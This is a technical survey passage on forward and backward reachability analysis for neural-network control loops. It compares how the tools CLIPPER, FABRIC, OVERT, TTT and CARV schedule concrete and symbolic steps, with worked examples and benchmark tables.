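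Akinwande and colleagues tested how much symbolic depth these savings allow on the aircraft attitude model. OVERTVerify, the forward tool of Sidrane and colleagues, exceeded three hours at a depth of 3, while OvertPoly stayed below that limit at a depth of 20. But at depth 20, OvertPoly's boxes were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. With a fixed time limit, OvertPoly would produce an answer more often, though it might be too loose to certify safety.

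These are forward results, but FABRIC also provides evidence for the enclosures in the backward direction. For three controllers of the car model, Akinwande and colleagues computed boxes with a symbolic depth of 5 in 55 to 101 seconds. HyBReach-MILP, the symbolic version of BReach-MILP, took 4,740 to 5,501 seconds and returned boxes 11 to 12 times as large. HyBReach-MILP bounds the dynamics more precisely, but its solver often reached the time limit before finishing. On TORA, where neither method came near the limit, HyBReach-MILP was faster and tighter than FABRIC run without repeated shrinking of the region.

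The dependency graph probably saves less in the backward direction. The cruise controller uses the gap between the two cars, so a limit on the follower's speed in the target also restricts where the lead car can have been earlier. Without the network, the box for the lead car would still be valid, since fewer constraints admit more states, but it could be looser. FABRIC's two-step problem includes the network and the dynamics of every state variable at both steps.

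### CLIPPER: linear bounds through the whole horizon

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a forward algorithm that treats the closed loop over all time steps as one long network, with the nonlinear terms of the dynamics as extra units. It bounds this network by CROWN-style substitution instead of solving a MILP.

CLIPPER first runs a concrete pass from the initial box over the whole horizon. If the resulting boxes prove the property, the analysis ends. Otherwise, the bounds for the symbolic computation have to hold over these boxes.

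On each region, CLIPPER replaces OvertPoly's enclosure of a nonlinear term with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. It chooses a slope for each bound, then shifts the bound just far enough to contain the enclosure at every grid point. For example, suppose the enclosure's upper values for x² are 1, 0.25 and 4 at the grid points −1, 0.5 and 2. A slope of 1 needs an offset of 2, which gives the upper bound x + 2. A slope of 0 gives the constant 4, which is valid but looser. Every slope yields a valid bound, so CLIPPER can safely use gradient descent to search for a good one.

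It can now bound a state variable at time t by substituting these lines backwards through all the earlier steps. The result contains only the initial state and the disturbances ε:

xᵢ(t) ≥ a·x(0) + c₀·ε(0) + … + cₜ₋₁·ε(t−1) + b.

The right-hand side is smallest over a box when each variable is at the end of its range that minimizes its term, so finding this minimum requires no LP solver or 0–1 variables. For a linear loop x' = Mx, the coefficients a are a row of Mᵗ, so the result is the tightest box.

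For nonlinear loops the bounds may still be too loose, in which case CLIPPER splits the problem. It can split a ReLU unit's input at zero, so that the unit is on in one part and off in the other. It can also split the range of a state variable, either at the start or at a later time step, which allows tighter bounds on every nonlinear term that depends on that variable. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each possible split would improve the final bound, and chooses the one with the largest estimated improvement. After splitting a state variable, it runs a new concrete pass from each part, because smaller regions allow tighter lines. The property holds if CLIPPER proves it for every part, since each run of the system belongs to at least one of them.

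This is again branch-and-bound, and the number of parts can still grow exponentially. But each part needs only a round of substitutions instead of an LP, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many parts at once.

### Results on the ARCH-COMP 2025 benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the neural network control problems of ARCH-COMP 2025, an annual competition for verification tools. The suite has 12 instances from nine systems. They compared CLIPPER with OvertPoly, OVERTVerify, and three tools that took part in the competition. Of these three, CORA represents sets with shapes more flexible than boxes, immrax uses interval methods, and CROWN-Reach combines CROWN-style bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the dynamics.

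The table gives times in seconds, and the brackets give the numbers of state variables and time steps. An asterisk marks a specification that does not hold, in which case the time is for computing the reachable sets. A cross means the tool failed or was too imprecise, and a dash means it does not support the instance.

| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
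|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6, 50) | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA 1 (4, 20) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 | 984 |
| TORA 2* (4, 10) | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| TORA 3* (4, 10) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Car (4, 50) | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Pendulum* (2, 20) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* (12, 20) | 14.6 | × | 61.1 | × | – | – |
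| Attitude control (6, 30) | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor (12, 50) | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4, 40) | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation 1 (4, 30) | 865.1 | 265.1 | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation 2 (4, 30) | 105.5 | 7.4 | × | × | – | – |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, CORA 8 and immrax 7. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. The two MILP tools could run only four instances, mostly because they require ReLU controllers and many of the other instances use sigmoid or tanh units. CLIPPER was faster on all four, and about 800 times faster than OvertPoly on TORA 1. Some of this speedup may come from hardware, since CLIPPER can compute bounds on a GPU.

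CORA was faster on the car and both navigation problems, and it produced the smallest final sets on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect. In these three problems the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns, so CLIPPER's boxes fit it badly and CLIPPER has to split more often to compensate.

The comparison covers discrete time only. CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach competed on continuous-time versions of the problems, and the researchers had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code to run it here. The times therefore do not show how these tools perform under competition conditions.

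The benchmarks also don't test how well splitting ReLU units works in CLIPPER. It never split one, because most of the looseness came from the dynamics. Splitting state variables at later time steps did help. With 96 parts, the final boxes for the car and the attitude model were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than when CLIPPER could split only the initial box.

In a separate experiment, Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to an emergency braking system whose controller reads camera images. An earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of these, partly with an argument about braking distances that needs no analysis of the network.

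### What a backward CLIPPER would need

CLIPPER's results are all for forward reachability, where the substitution ends at the initial state, whose box the analyst knows. In backward reachability, the known box is the target, at the other end of the run.

The same substitution would still give linear bounds on the final state s₀ in terms of the unknown earlier state sₖ. The condition that s₀ lies in the target would turn these bounds into linear inequalities on sₖ. For two steps of the scalar example with loose control limits, the substitution gives

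s₀ ≥ 0.2906·s₂ − 0.7094.

Since s₀ is at most 1, s₂ is at most 5.88, the same bound the symbolic LP gives. With n state variables and no disturbances, the tool would have to minimise and maximise each entry of sₖ under such inequalities. Each problem is an LP with only n variables, whatever the depth.

The regions are a bigger obstacle. CLIPPER's concrete pass starts from the initial box, which is often tiny. In the car problem, the starting position varies by only 0.05 along each axis, and only 7 of the controller's 500 ReLU units could be either on or off in the first concrete pass. A backward version would need a concrete backward pass to supply its regions, and that pass would start from the control limits or the whole operating region. On such large regions, many more units could be either on or off, and the flat bounds on the dynamics would be looser. CLIPPER would then have to split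 more often, and probably split ReLU units too. In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues likewise expect a given number of backward steps to take more computation than the same number of forward steps.

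## Alternating concrete and symbolic steps on a fixed schedule

Sidrane and colleagues combine concrete and symbolic steps in OVERT to balance tightness against solving time. Their hybrid-symbolic algorithm divides the horizon into blocks, takes concrete steps inside each block, then takes one symbolic step across the whole block. They developed it for forward reachability, and Rober and colleagues adapted it to backward reachability.

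### One block at a time

The user gives the algorithm a list of symbolic depths. The list 5, 10, 5, for example, covers 20 time steps and puts symbolic steps at times 5, 15 and 20. In the forward direction, a block of depth n runs as follows:

1. Bound the dynamics over the box that starts the block, store the bounds, and take a concrete step to the next box.
2. Repeat this from each new box until there are n − 1 concrete boxes, then bound the dynamics over the last of them. The tool now has n sets of bounds, one for each time step in the block.
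3. Put all n sets of bounds and n copies of the network into one MILP, with the first state in the box that started the block. Minimise and maximise each variable of the final state.
4. Start the next block from the resulting box.

The concrete boxes supply the regions on which the bounds hold, and the tool reports them as the reachable sets for the time steps inside the block. But the symbolic step doesn't start from any of them, so it doesn't propagate the false states they contain. Error passes from one block to the next only through the symbolic box at the boundary, because the next block treats every state in that box as reachable.

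In the backward version, the first block starts at the target and each later block starts at the last symbolic box. Each block needs one more region than in the forward version, because the bounds for a time step have to hold on the earlier of its two states. The tool already has a box for that state when it runs forwards, but when it runs backwards it must first find a region for the state, either from the control limits or by completing a concrete step there.

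### Four steps of the double integrator

Take the double integrator with the controller u = −0.5x − v, an exact network and the target [−1, 1]². Write A for M⁻¹, the matrix that takes a state one step back. A block of depth a followed by a block of depth b gives the half-widths

|Aᵇ| · |Aᵃ| r.

Concrete steps lose cancellations at every step, but this schedule loses them only between blocks.

For two blocks of depth 2,

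A² = [[−4, −6], [6, 5]].

The first block gives the tightest two-step box, (10, 11). The second block gives 4·10 + 6·11 = 106 for the position and 6·10 + 5·11 = 115 for the velocity. Concrete steps alone give (154, 307), and one symbolic step of depth 4 gives (26, 17).

The remaining error comes from the corners of the two-step box. A state at position 10 must have velocity −11 to reach the target, but the box also contains (10, 11), from which the system misses the target. The second block treats this corner as a state to be reached, and the corner's predecessor two steps earlier is (−106, 115).

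The position of the boundary also matters. The table compares several ways of covering the same four steps, listed in order from the target.

| Depths of the blocks | Half-widths | Area error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (154, 307) | 106 |
| 2, 2 | (106, 115) | 26.6 |
| 1, 3 | (74, 35) | 4.9 |
| 3, 1 | (26, 83) | 3.9 |
| 4 | (26, 17) | 0 |

Of the three schedules with two blocks, the evenly spaced one is by far the worst. Its boundary falls two steps back, where the true set fits its box worst. The shape factor is 6.9 there, compared with 2.5 one step back and 4.5 three steps back. A poor fit doesn't always lose this much tightness, since the coasting vehicle loses none at any boundary. But if a tool can estimate the shape of the true sets, a poor fit is a reason not to place a boundary at that step.

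A schedule that gives a tight final box can still leave false alarms at earlier steps. In the earlier example, the vehicle starts near x = 0 with a velocity between 14 and 16 and cannot be in the target after two or three steps. With two blocks of depth 2, the two-step box reaches a velocity of only 11, which rules out the target at that step. But the three-step box is concrete, with half-widths of (22, 53), so the check at step 3 is inconclusive. Starting with a block of depth 3 clears step 3, where the symbolic box reaches 13, but the two-step box is then concrete and reaches 19, so the check at step 2 is inconclusive. To settle both steps, the tool needs a symbolic result at each. Akinwande and colleagues' CLIPPER takes this approach in the forward direction, using symbolic computations to tighten the sets at the time steps where the concrete check fails.

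Loose concrete boxes inside a block can also affect the symbolic box indirectly, by loosening the relaxations. An exact encoding of this linear loop has no relaxations, so the (22, 53) box does not affect the four-step result. If the tool instead used CROWN's lines for the two-unit network, the band around the true control would have width 64 on this box, compared with 24 on the tightest three-step box and 96 with concrete steps throughout. The earlier symbolic step would therefore tighten the relaxation, but the band would still be 2.7 times as wide as on the tightest box.

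In OVERT, a larger region loosens the bounds on terms in the dynamics such as sin θ. Using more segments can compensate for this, but usually requires more 0–1 variables. A loose concrete box can therefore make the symbolic step slower as well as less tight.

### Why deeper blocks are not always tighter

Longer blocks do not always give tighter boxes, even though they mean fewer boundaries. Kühn's rotating square is a simple example. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees about the origin, and the analysis starts from a box of half-width 1 and runs for 12 steps. The direction of time makes no difference here.

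With depth 1, the half-width grows by a factor of √2 per step and reaches 64 after 12 steps. A block of depth 2 turns the square by 90 degrees, so the square fits its box exactly and the half-width stays at 1. A block of depth 3 turns the square by 135 degrees, which leaves it standing on a corner at the end of each block, and the half-width reaches 4 after four blocks. Depth 3 therefore takes more computation than depth 2 and gives a box four times as wide.

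Depth 3 puts boundaries at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12, while depth 2 puts them at every even step. The extra width comes from the boundaries at 3 and 9, which the depth-2 schedule doesn't have. Removing a boundary and changing nothing else can never loosen the result. For a linear loop this follows from the inequality

|Aᵃ⁺ᵇ| ≤ |Aᵇ| · |Aᵃ|,

which holds for every entry. It also holds for relaxed systems if the constraints stay the same, by the argument that a symbolic box lies inside the corresponding concrete one. A depth of 6 must therefore do at least as well as depths 2 and 3, because both of those schedules include its boundaries at 6 and 12. It gives a half-width of 1.

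The double integrator shows the same effect to a lesser degree. With blocks of depth d, long-run growth depends on |Aᵈ| instead of |A|, and the average growth per step is the d-th root of the spectral radius of |Aᵈ|. The table gives this growth rate for both examples.

| Depth | Double integrator | 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.00 |
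| 5 | 2.24 | 1.07 |
| True sets | 2.00 | 1.00 |

For the double integrator, depth 5 is slightly worse than depth 4. At all of these depths, the error still grows exponentially with the horizon, but much more slowly. With blocks of depth 4, the ratio of the box's width to the tightest box's width grows by about 9% per step on average, instead of doubling. As the depth increases further, the growth rate approaches that of the true sets, though not steadily.

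These calculations treat every block as exact and so ignore solver time limits, which can give shorter blocks a further advantage.

### The backward experiment on a ground robot

Rober and colleagues tested a schedule of this kind on a nonlinear version of their ground robot. A network with three hidden layers of ten ReLU units chooses the robot's speed and heading. They trained the network on about a million samples of the steering rule they had used for the linear robot.

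The first safety check used nine concrete steps, and the boxes stayed clear of the starting square, which lay to the left of the obstacle. The boxes moved steadily to the right, whereas for the linear robot they had stayed near the obstacle. This movement came from a real fault in the controller rather than from accumulated error. The training data gave headings between 0 and 2π, so on the right of the obstacle the heading jumped from near 0 just above the horizontal axis to near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between the two it has to output π, which sends the robot left into the obstacle. Simulations confirmed that the robot did this from states close to the axis. If the training data had used headings between −π and π, the jump would have been on the left, and the backward boxes would have reached the starting square.

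In the hybrid-symbolic test, Rober and colleagues chose an arbitrary target and took a symbolic step after every third concrete step. They compared the boxes from both kinds of step with the true sets, which they estimated from 50,000 sampled states. The symbolic boxes were tighter than the concrete ones, but both became looser further back in time. They attribute this loosening to error accumulated in the concrete steps and to the true sets becoming less rectangular.

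The published result is a plot, without areas, error values or solving times. It supports the claim that symbolic steps help in the backward direction with nonlinear dynamics, but it doesn't show how much they help or how much solving time they add. Rober and colleagues did not compare different spacings. They also did not measure the tightest box at each step, which would have separated the accumulated error from the shape error. Concrete steps were already enough for the safety check, so the experiment does not include a case where a symbolic step changed the outcome.

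It is also unclear how far each symbolic chain extended. Rober and colleagues give constraints for a symbolic step that extend to the target, but they describe their schedule as similar to OVERT's, where the chain ends at the last symbolic box. If the chains ended at the target, earlier boxes could affect the symbolic ones only by loosening the bounds on the dynamics or limiting the intermediate states. If the chains ended at the last symbolic box, false states from each block would also carry over to the next. In either case, the plotted boxes could have loosened over time.

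### A pendulum that concrete steps cannot certify

In some of OVERT's forward experiments, the schedule does change the verification result. An inverted pendulum starts between 1 and 1.2 radians from upright, and a controller trained by imitation has to return it to upright. The safety property limits overshoot by requiring the angle to stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. Sidrane and colleagues tested two controllers, S1 with two layers of 25 ReLU units and S2 with two layers of 50. For both, they took symbolic steps at time steps 10, 20 and 25.

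The schedule proved the property for both controllers, while concrete steps alone gave boxes too loose to prove it for either. With two state variables, both methods solve 100 optimisation problems over 25 steps, but the schedule makes 12 of them symbolic. Those 12 problems probably account for most of the rise in S2's time from under 4 minutes to just under 12 minutes.

The double integrator may explain why the blocks made such a difference. Its concrete forward boxes from [−1, 1]² settle at half-widths of 1.2 and 0.6. With blocks of depth 2, the half-widths at the boundaries are (0.69, 0.63) after two steps and (0.45, 0.41) after four, and they keep shrinking by about a third per block. Even a shallow symbolic step can therefore be enough to make the boxes shrink when they otherwise never would. A stabilised pendulum has a similar structure, in that its controller makes the velocity counteract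 the angle, but its dynamics are nonlinear and the numbers will differ.

Sidrane and colleagues also tested a pendulum controller for which concrete steps alone were enough. It had a single layer of 25 tanh units, and they bounded it with straight segments, as they did the dynamics. After 20 steps, the concrete and symbolic boxes were both close to the simulated runs.

### Shorter blocks for TORA and the car

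The TORA cart and the car have four state variables and more complicated controllers or dynamics, so Sidrane and colleagues shortened both the horizon and the blocks. They took symbolic steps at times 5, 10 and 15 for TORA and at 5 and 10 for the car. For the largest controllers, the schedule improved on concrete steps less than it had for the pendulum. The researchers attribute this partly to the shorter blocks, which they needed to keep the MILPs solvable.

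For TORA, the symbolic steps may not have been necessary. Akinwande and colleagues used only concrete steps on their version of the problem and proved that all four state variables stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. Sidrane and colleagues had to show this for only one of the variables over 15 steps, and their run with the largest controller took more than 18 hours.

Sidrane and Tumova later measured the gain with their error ratio on the two smaller car problems, C1 and C2, whose controllers each have one layer, with 100 and 200 units respectively.

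| | C1, concrete | C1, schedule | C2, concrete | C2, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error by volume | 37.7 | 4.90 | 37.9 | 5.29 |
| Error by half-widths | 1.88 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| Time (s) | 10.3 | 400 | 11.1 | 378 |

Measured by half-width, the schedule removed about 65% of the excess on both problems, though the improvement looks much larger when measured by volume. It took 34 to 39 times as much computation, almost all of which must have gone into the two symbolic steps of depth 5. Eight of the ten boxes are still concrete, although the later ones benefit from starting at a symbolic box.

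The property to check was that the car reaches a goal near the origin within ten steps. The boxes never touched the goal, which proves that the car does not get there in time. This is little evidence that the boxes were tight, because the car starts about 10.5 units away and at its initial speed would cover about 3 units in the two seconds available.

In a longer, more demanding version of the problem, Akinwande and colleagues gave the car 50 steps to reach the goal and used five symbolic blocks of depth 10. Both OVERTVerify and OvertPoly proved that the car reaches the goal. OvertPoly's final box was about 60% larger in volume than OVERTVerify's, but it took a quarter of the time. Akinwande and colleagues did not report a run with only concrete steps, so it is unclear how much the schedule contributed to the proof.

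In all these experiments, people chose the block lengths. Sidrane and Tumova call OVERT's schedules hand-tuned and ad hoc, and they developed an algorithm to choose the steps automatically.

### Why cruise control gained little

In the cruise-control problem, the follower has to keep a safe distance from the braking lead car. The property concerns the quantity

y = (lead position − follower position) − 1.4 · (follower speed),

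which must stay above 10. Sidrane and colleagues ran 55 steps with symbolic steps at times 20, 40 and 55. The run took only 1.24 times as long as S2, despite having three times as many state variables and more than twice as many steps. It proved the property, but the sets for y were only modestly tighter than with concrete steps. The researchers put this down to inherent properties of the closed loop and do not go into detail.

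The equations suggest a more specific reason. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the lead car's position p, speed s and acceleration a follow

p' = p + 0.1s, s' = s + 0.1a, a' = 0.8a − 0.4 − 0.00002s².

All the coefficients on the state variables are positive, apart from the tiny friction term. As with the coasting vehicle, nothing can cancel, so concrete steps already return nearly the tightest boxes. The same holds for the part of the follower's equations that does not involve the controller. Akinwande and colleagues also point out that each variable's update depends on only two or three state variables, so few terms could cancel.

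Cancellations can still arise through the network, which reduces the follower's acceleration when the follower is going too fast, so they should appear mainly in the follower's acceleration and speed. This fits Sidrane and colleagues' second plot, which shows the two cars' speeds. The symbolic sets follow the simulated runs closely, and the concrete sets are visibly looser. But y depends heavily on the positions. Each car's starting position varies by 1 unit and its speed by only 0.2, and the uncertainty in position carries over unchanged from step to step. Tighter bounds on the follower's speed therefore have a limited effect on y. Without the network's weights this explanation is only qualitative, but an analyst could check for this kind of structure before committing to the extra computation that symbolic steps require.

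### The comparison with NNV

Sidrane and colleagues also compared OVERT with NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets one step at a time using polytopes. On S1, OVERT proved the property in 99 seconds, while NNV took 483 seconds and produced sets too loose to prove it. On T1, the TORA problem with the smallest controller, OVERT took less than four minutes. NNV did not finish within 12 hours, and by the eighth step it was tracking nearly two million polytopes.

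This comparison is weak evidence about either tool's best performance. NNV supported only continuous-time systems at the time, so Sidrane and colleagues added discrete-time support themselves. On S1, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's during the first 20 steps. After that, with widths around a million, they no longer contained the true reachable states, and at the last two steps they collapsed to lines. Sidrane and colleagues suspect numerical errors. A valid over-approximation must contain every reachable state, so the final sets don't show how loose NNV's method is.

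The comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule either, because the tools also differ in how they bound the dynamics, how they treat the network and which shapes they use. The pendulum runs with and without symbolic steps are better evidence of the schedule's effect, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

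## Choosing automatically when to take a symbolic step

OVERT's fixed schedules require someone to try out block lengths beforehand, and a schedule that suits one controller may fail for another. Two later algorithms choose the symbolic steps while they run. In TTT, by Sidrane and Tumova, the choice depends on how much computing time is left. In CARV, by Rober and How, it depends on which boxes touch an unsafe region. Both groups tested their algorithms only in the forward direction but say the algorithms also work backwards.

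### TTT: a search followed by jumps

The user gives TTT a horizon of n time steps and a time budget. TTT tries to minimise the total error of the n boxes within that budget.

The algorithm begins with a search phase. It computes symbolic boxes of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on, each directly from the initial set rather than from an earlier box. Each query gives the box for one more time step. Sidrane and Tumova put the tightest boxes at the start because errors there compound over all the later steps.

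After each query, TTT checks whether it can afford a deeper one. It divides the query's solving time by its depth and keeps the largest value so far as its estimate t_est of the time per step. If the search has reached depth d, the next query would cover d + 1 steps, and the rest of the analysis would have to cover the other n − d − 1. The predicted time for both is

(d + 1)·t_est + (n − d − 1)·t_est = n·t_est.

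If this is less than the remaining budget, the search continues. Otherwise TTT enters its jump phase and covers the remaining n − d steps with symbolic steps of depth d or less. Each jump starts from the box where the previous one ended, and concrete boxes fill the times in between. If every jump had the full depth d, the last one might be very short and give a loose final box. TTT therefore makes the jumps nearly equal:

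number of jumps = ⌈(n − d)/d⌉, depth of each = ⌈(n − d)/(number of jumps)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the horizon is 25 and the search ends at depth 10, TTT takes jumps of 8 and 7 steps instead of 10 and 5.

With an unlimited budget, the search covers the whole horizon and every box comes from a symbolic step that starts at the initial set. If the constraints are separable in the sense of Chen and colleagues, no other schedule with the same constraints gives tighter boxes.

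### Where the time estimate goes wrong

The estimate assumes that solving time is proportional to depth, though Sidrane and Tumova acknowledge that it can grow exponentially. Suppose a query of depth 1 takes one second, each further step doubles the time, the horizon is 10 and the budget is 64 seconds. After depth 5, TTT has used 31 seconds. The largest time per step so far is 16/5 = 3.2 seconds, so TTT predicts that the rest will take 32 seconds. It has 33 seconds left, so it continues. The query of depth 6 takes 32 seconds, and a jump over the last four steps takes another 8, so the run ends after 71 seconds, 7 over budget.

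Jumps can also take longer than search queries of the same depth, because they may start from a larger box, where more ReLU units can be either on or off.

To limit overruns, TTT gives the solver a time limit, which the researchers tuned by hand. If the solver times out during the search, TTT starts jumping. If it times out during a jump, TTT makes the following jumps one step shallower. But the solver must keep running until it finds a feasible solution whose relative gap to the proven bound is below 50%, so it can run far past the limit if its first solutions are poor.

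A larger budget doesn't guarantee tighter boxes either. Kühn's square, which turns by 45 degrees per step, gives an example with a half-width of 1 and a horizon of 8. If the budget allows a search to depth 2, all the jumps have depth 2, the square's sides are parallel to the axes at every boundary, and the final half-width is 1. If a larger budget allows a search to depth 3, the first jump has depth 3, and TTT covers the remaining five steps with jumps of 3 and 2. At step 3 the square stands on a corner, and its box has half-width √2. The second jump turns this box by 135 degrees, which widens it to 2, and the final half-width is also 2, double that obtained with the smaller budget. In Sidrane and Tumova's experiments, the error generally fell as the budget rose, but not with every increase.

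### Results against the hand-tuned schedules

Sidrane and Tumova ran TTT with various budgets on four forward problems from OVERT. The table gives the results for the two car problems, where an error of 1 is ideal.

| | One-step | Hand-tuned | TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, error by volume | 37.7 | 4.90 | 3.89 |
| C1, error by half-widths | 1.88 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| C1, time (s) | 10.3 | 400 | 117 |
| C2, error by volume | 37.9 | 5.29 | 4.43 |
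| C2, error by half-widths | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| C2, time (s) | 11.1 | 378 | 131 |

TTT took 71% less time than the hand-tuned schedule on C1 and 65% less on C2, with slightly smaller errors. The hand-tuned schedule left the early boxes concrete, while TTT's search makes them symbolic too. Because the error measure counts all ten boxes, this probably explains part of the reduction in error.

The gains were smaller on the other two problems. On the pendulum S1, TTT took 21% less time than the hand-tuned schedule and had a smaller error. When it was allowed more time than the schedule, its error was 40% lower. On the TORA problem T1, it took 24% less time, and its errors were within 2% of the hand-tuned schedule's. Some boxes were looser than the hand-tuned schedule's, even though the total error was similar or lower.

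These comparisons somewhat favor TTT. For each problem, the researchers picked a run that roughly matched or beat the hand-tuned error in less time, while someone with a new problem has to choose a budget without knowing how the error depends on it. However, the hand-tuned times don't include the time spent finding the schedule.

Sidrane and Tumova report errors and times but do not say whether the tighter boxes proved any property that the looser ones could not. Rober and How criticise TTT for ignoring the unsafe region, since it may then tighten boxes that were already far from that region and leave a critical one loose.

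### CARV: tighten a box only when it touches danger

A loose box does no harm as long as it stays clear of the unsafe region. CARV, short for Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification, therefore takes concrete steps by default. The user sets a maximum symbolic depth, k_max. At each time step t, CARV works as follows:

1. Take a concrete step to get the box for time t. If it avoids the unsafe region, go on to the next time step.
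2. If it touches the unsafe region, look back from time t − 2 to time t − k_max for boxes that are already symbolic. Recompute the box for time t by a symbolic step from each of them, the most recent first, and stop as soon as the result is clear.
3. If CARV reaches time t − k_max and finds only a concrete box there, build a chain of symbolic steps from the initial set to time t. Every step in the chain has depth k_max, except that the first may be shorter.
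4. If the box still touches the unsafe region, stop and report that the analysis could not verify safety. Otherwise, take the next concrete step from the new box.

Suppose k_max is 10 and the first conflict is at step 35. CARV then computes new symbolic boxes for steps 5, 15, 25 and 35 and leaves the others unchanged. If the box for step 38 also touches the unsafe region, CARV first tries a symbolic step of depth 3 from step 35, which takes much less computation than a new chain.

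Rober and How compute both kinds of step with CROWN, so they don't need to solve a MILP, but deep symbolic steps still take a lot of time and memory.

### Tests on three vehicles

The first test is a double integrator with a time step of 0.2 seconds. Its controller has three hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 ReLU units. The position must stay above 0 and the velocity above −1 for 30 steps. With k_max set to 15, the first conflict came at step 5. CARV replaced the box at that step with one computed symbolically from the initial set, then handled the remaining steps in the same way.

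The second test uses a ground robot that moves at constant speed while a network controls how fast it turns. The robot has to reach the origin without hitting either of two round obstacles, and the analysis covers 52 steps. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) adds a nonlinear quadrotor with six state variables. The table gives times in seconds.

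| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | 20.79 | 540.10 | not verified |
| Pure symbolic | 29.42 | out of memory | not verified |
| Fixed schedule | 1.77, not verified | 9.71, not verified | 35.41, not verified |
| CARV | 3.11 | 9.32 | 32.48 |

Partitioning, which splits the initial set and analyses each part separately, needed 648 parts and 33,696 concrete boxes for the robot, and used all 32 GB of the machine's memory. The pure symbolic method ran out of memory after 40 boxes and 390 seconds. The fixed schedule took a symbolic step every ten steps, and two of its boxes near the end touched an obstacle.

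CARV, also with a k_max of 10, took only concrete steps until about step 35, when a box touched the second obstacle. It then built its chain back to the initial set. Its total time was almost the same as the fixed schedule's, so its main benefit on this problem was the safety proof. On the double integrator, CARV took longer than the fixed schedule, but again only CARV's boxes proved safety.

### How the depth limit affects the result

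Rober and How repeated the robot test with depth limits from 6 to 24. Both CARV and the fixed schedule failed with limits of 6 and 7, and both succeeded with 8. With every larger limit they tested, CARV succeeded and the fixed schedule failed.

Deeper symbolic steps made the fixed schedule worse, probably because longer blocks contain longer runs of concrete boxes, and the last boxes in each run are the loosest. If one of these boxes lies near an obstacle, the check fails there no matter how tight the next symbolic box is. CARV puts a symbolic box at the time step where the conflict occurs, so it depends less on where the blocks end.

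In another experiment, they enlarged both obstacles, whose original radii were 2.2 and 1.6. The fixed schedule with blocks of 8 failed once the radii had grown by 0.002. Partitioning with the same 648 parts worked up to an increase of 0.11. CARV worked up to 0.20 with a limit of 10 and up to 0.29 with a limit of 24. The latter is close to the maximum of 0.33 that, according to Rober and How, any method using a single box per time step can verify. CARV's runtime rose as the obstacles grew, because larger obstacles caused more conflicts.

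Rober and How want to prove that if CARV succeeds with one depth limit, it also succeeds with every larger one. A small linear example shows that the published algorithm does not always have this property. The example uses the rotating square in x and y, with half-width 1, and adds a variable z that starts at 0 and grows by 1 per step. A state is unsafe if x ≥ 1.5 and z is between 3.5 and 4.5, which can happen only at step 4. The system is safe because four turns of 45 degrees map the square onto itself, so x is at most 1 at that step.

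The concrete box at step 4 has half-width 4 in x and touches the unsafe region. With a limit of 2, CARV builds a chain through step 2, where the square fits its box exactly, and gets the correct half-width of 1. With a limit of 3, the chain goes through step 1, where the square stands on a corner, so the half-width at step 4 is 2 and CARV fails. With a limit of 4, a single symbolic step from the initial set gives a half-width of 1 again. Trying some smaller depths before giving up would fix this example but would take more computation.

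### Choosing between a budget and a constraint

TTT suits an analyst who wants generally tight boxes, for example to check them later against obstacles whose positions are not yet known. But it uses its budget even when concrete steps would be enough. The largest boxes also contribute most to its error measure, whether or not they are near the unsafe region.

CARV takes hardly longer than concrete analysis if no box causes a conflict, but its runtime is harder to predict because the number of conflicts is unknown in advance. In the robot tests, it took longest when it failed, because it tried every available refinement before stopping. It stops at the first time step it cannot prove safe and provides no boxes for later steps. If the obstacles move, the analyst has to check all the boxes again, and the concrete ones may be too loose for the new positions.

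The published results do not show which algorithm is better on a given problem. Rober and How compare CARV with a fixed schedule but not with TTT, and TTT's experiments use MILPs instead of CROWN. Rober and How also suggest combining the two by using TTT's heuristic to choose CARV's depth limit, which they set by hand.

The more recent forward tool CLIPPER also uses symbolic computation only where the concrete check fails. Its symbolic bounds, unlike CARV's, always go back to the initial set in one computation, however late the failed step is, so the user doesn't have to set a depth limit. Some error from the concrete boxes still enters the symbolic bounds, because CLIPPER relaxes the network and the dynamics over those boxes. Akinwande and colleagues did not include CARV or TTT in their comparison.

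### What changes in the backward direction

For linear dynamics, backward analysis hardly needs a scheduler. Because LPs are quick to solve, HyBReach-LP, by Rober and colleagues, takes a symbolic step from the target at every time step, as TTT would with an unlimited budget. Scheduling matters more for nonlinear dynamics, where each symbolic step requires a MILP. In FABRIC, users still choose the number of backward steps. Akinwande and colleagues combined forward analysis with five backward steps for TORA, three for the car and two for the attitude model, all symbolic. They leave automating this choice to future work.

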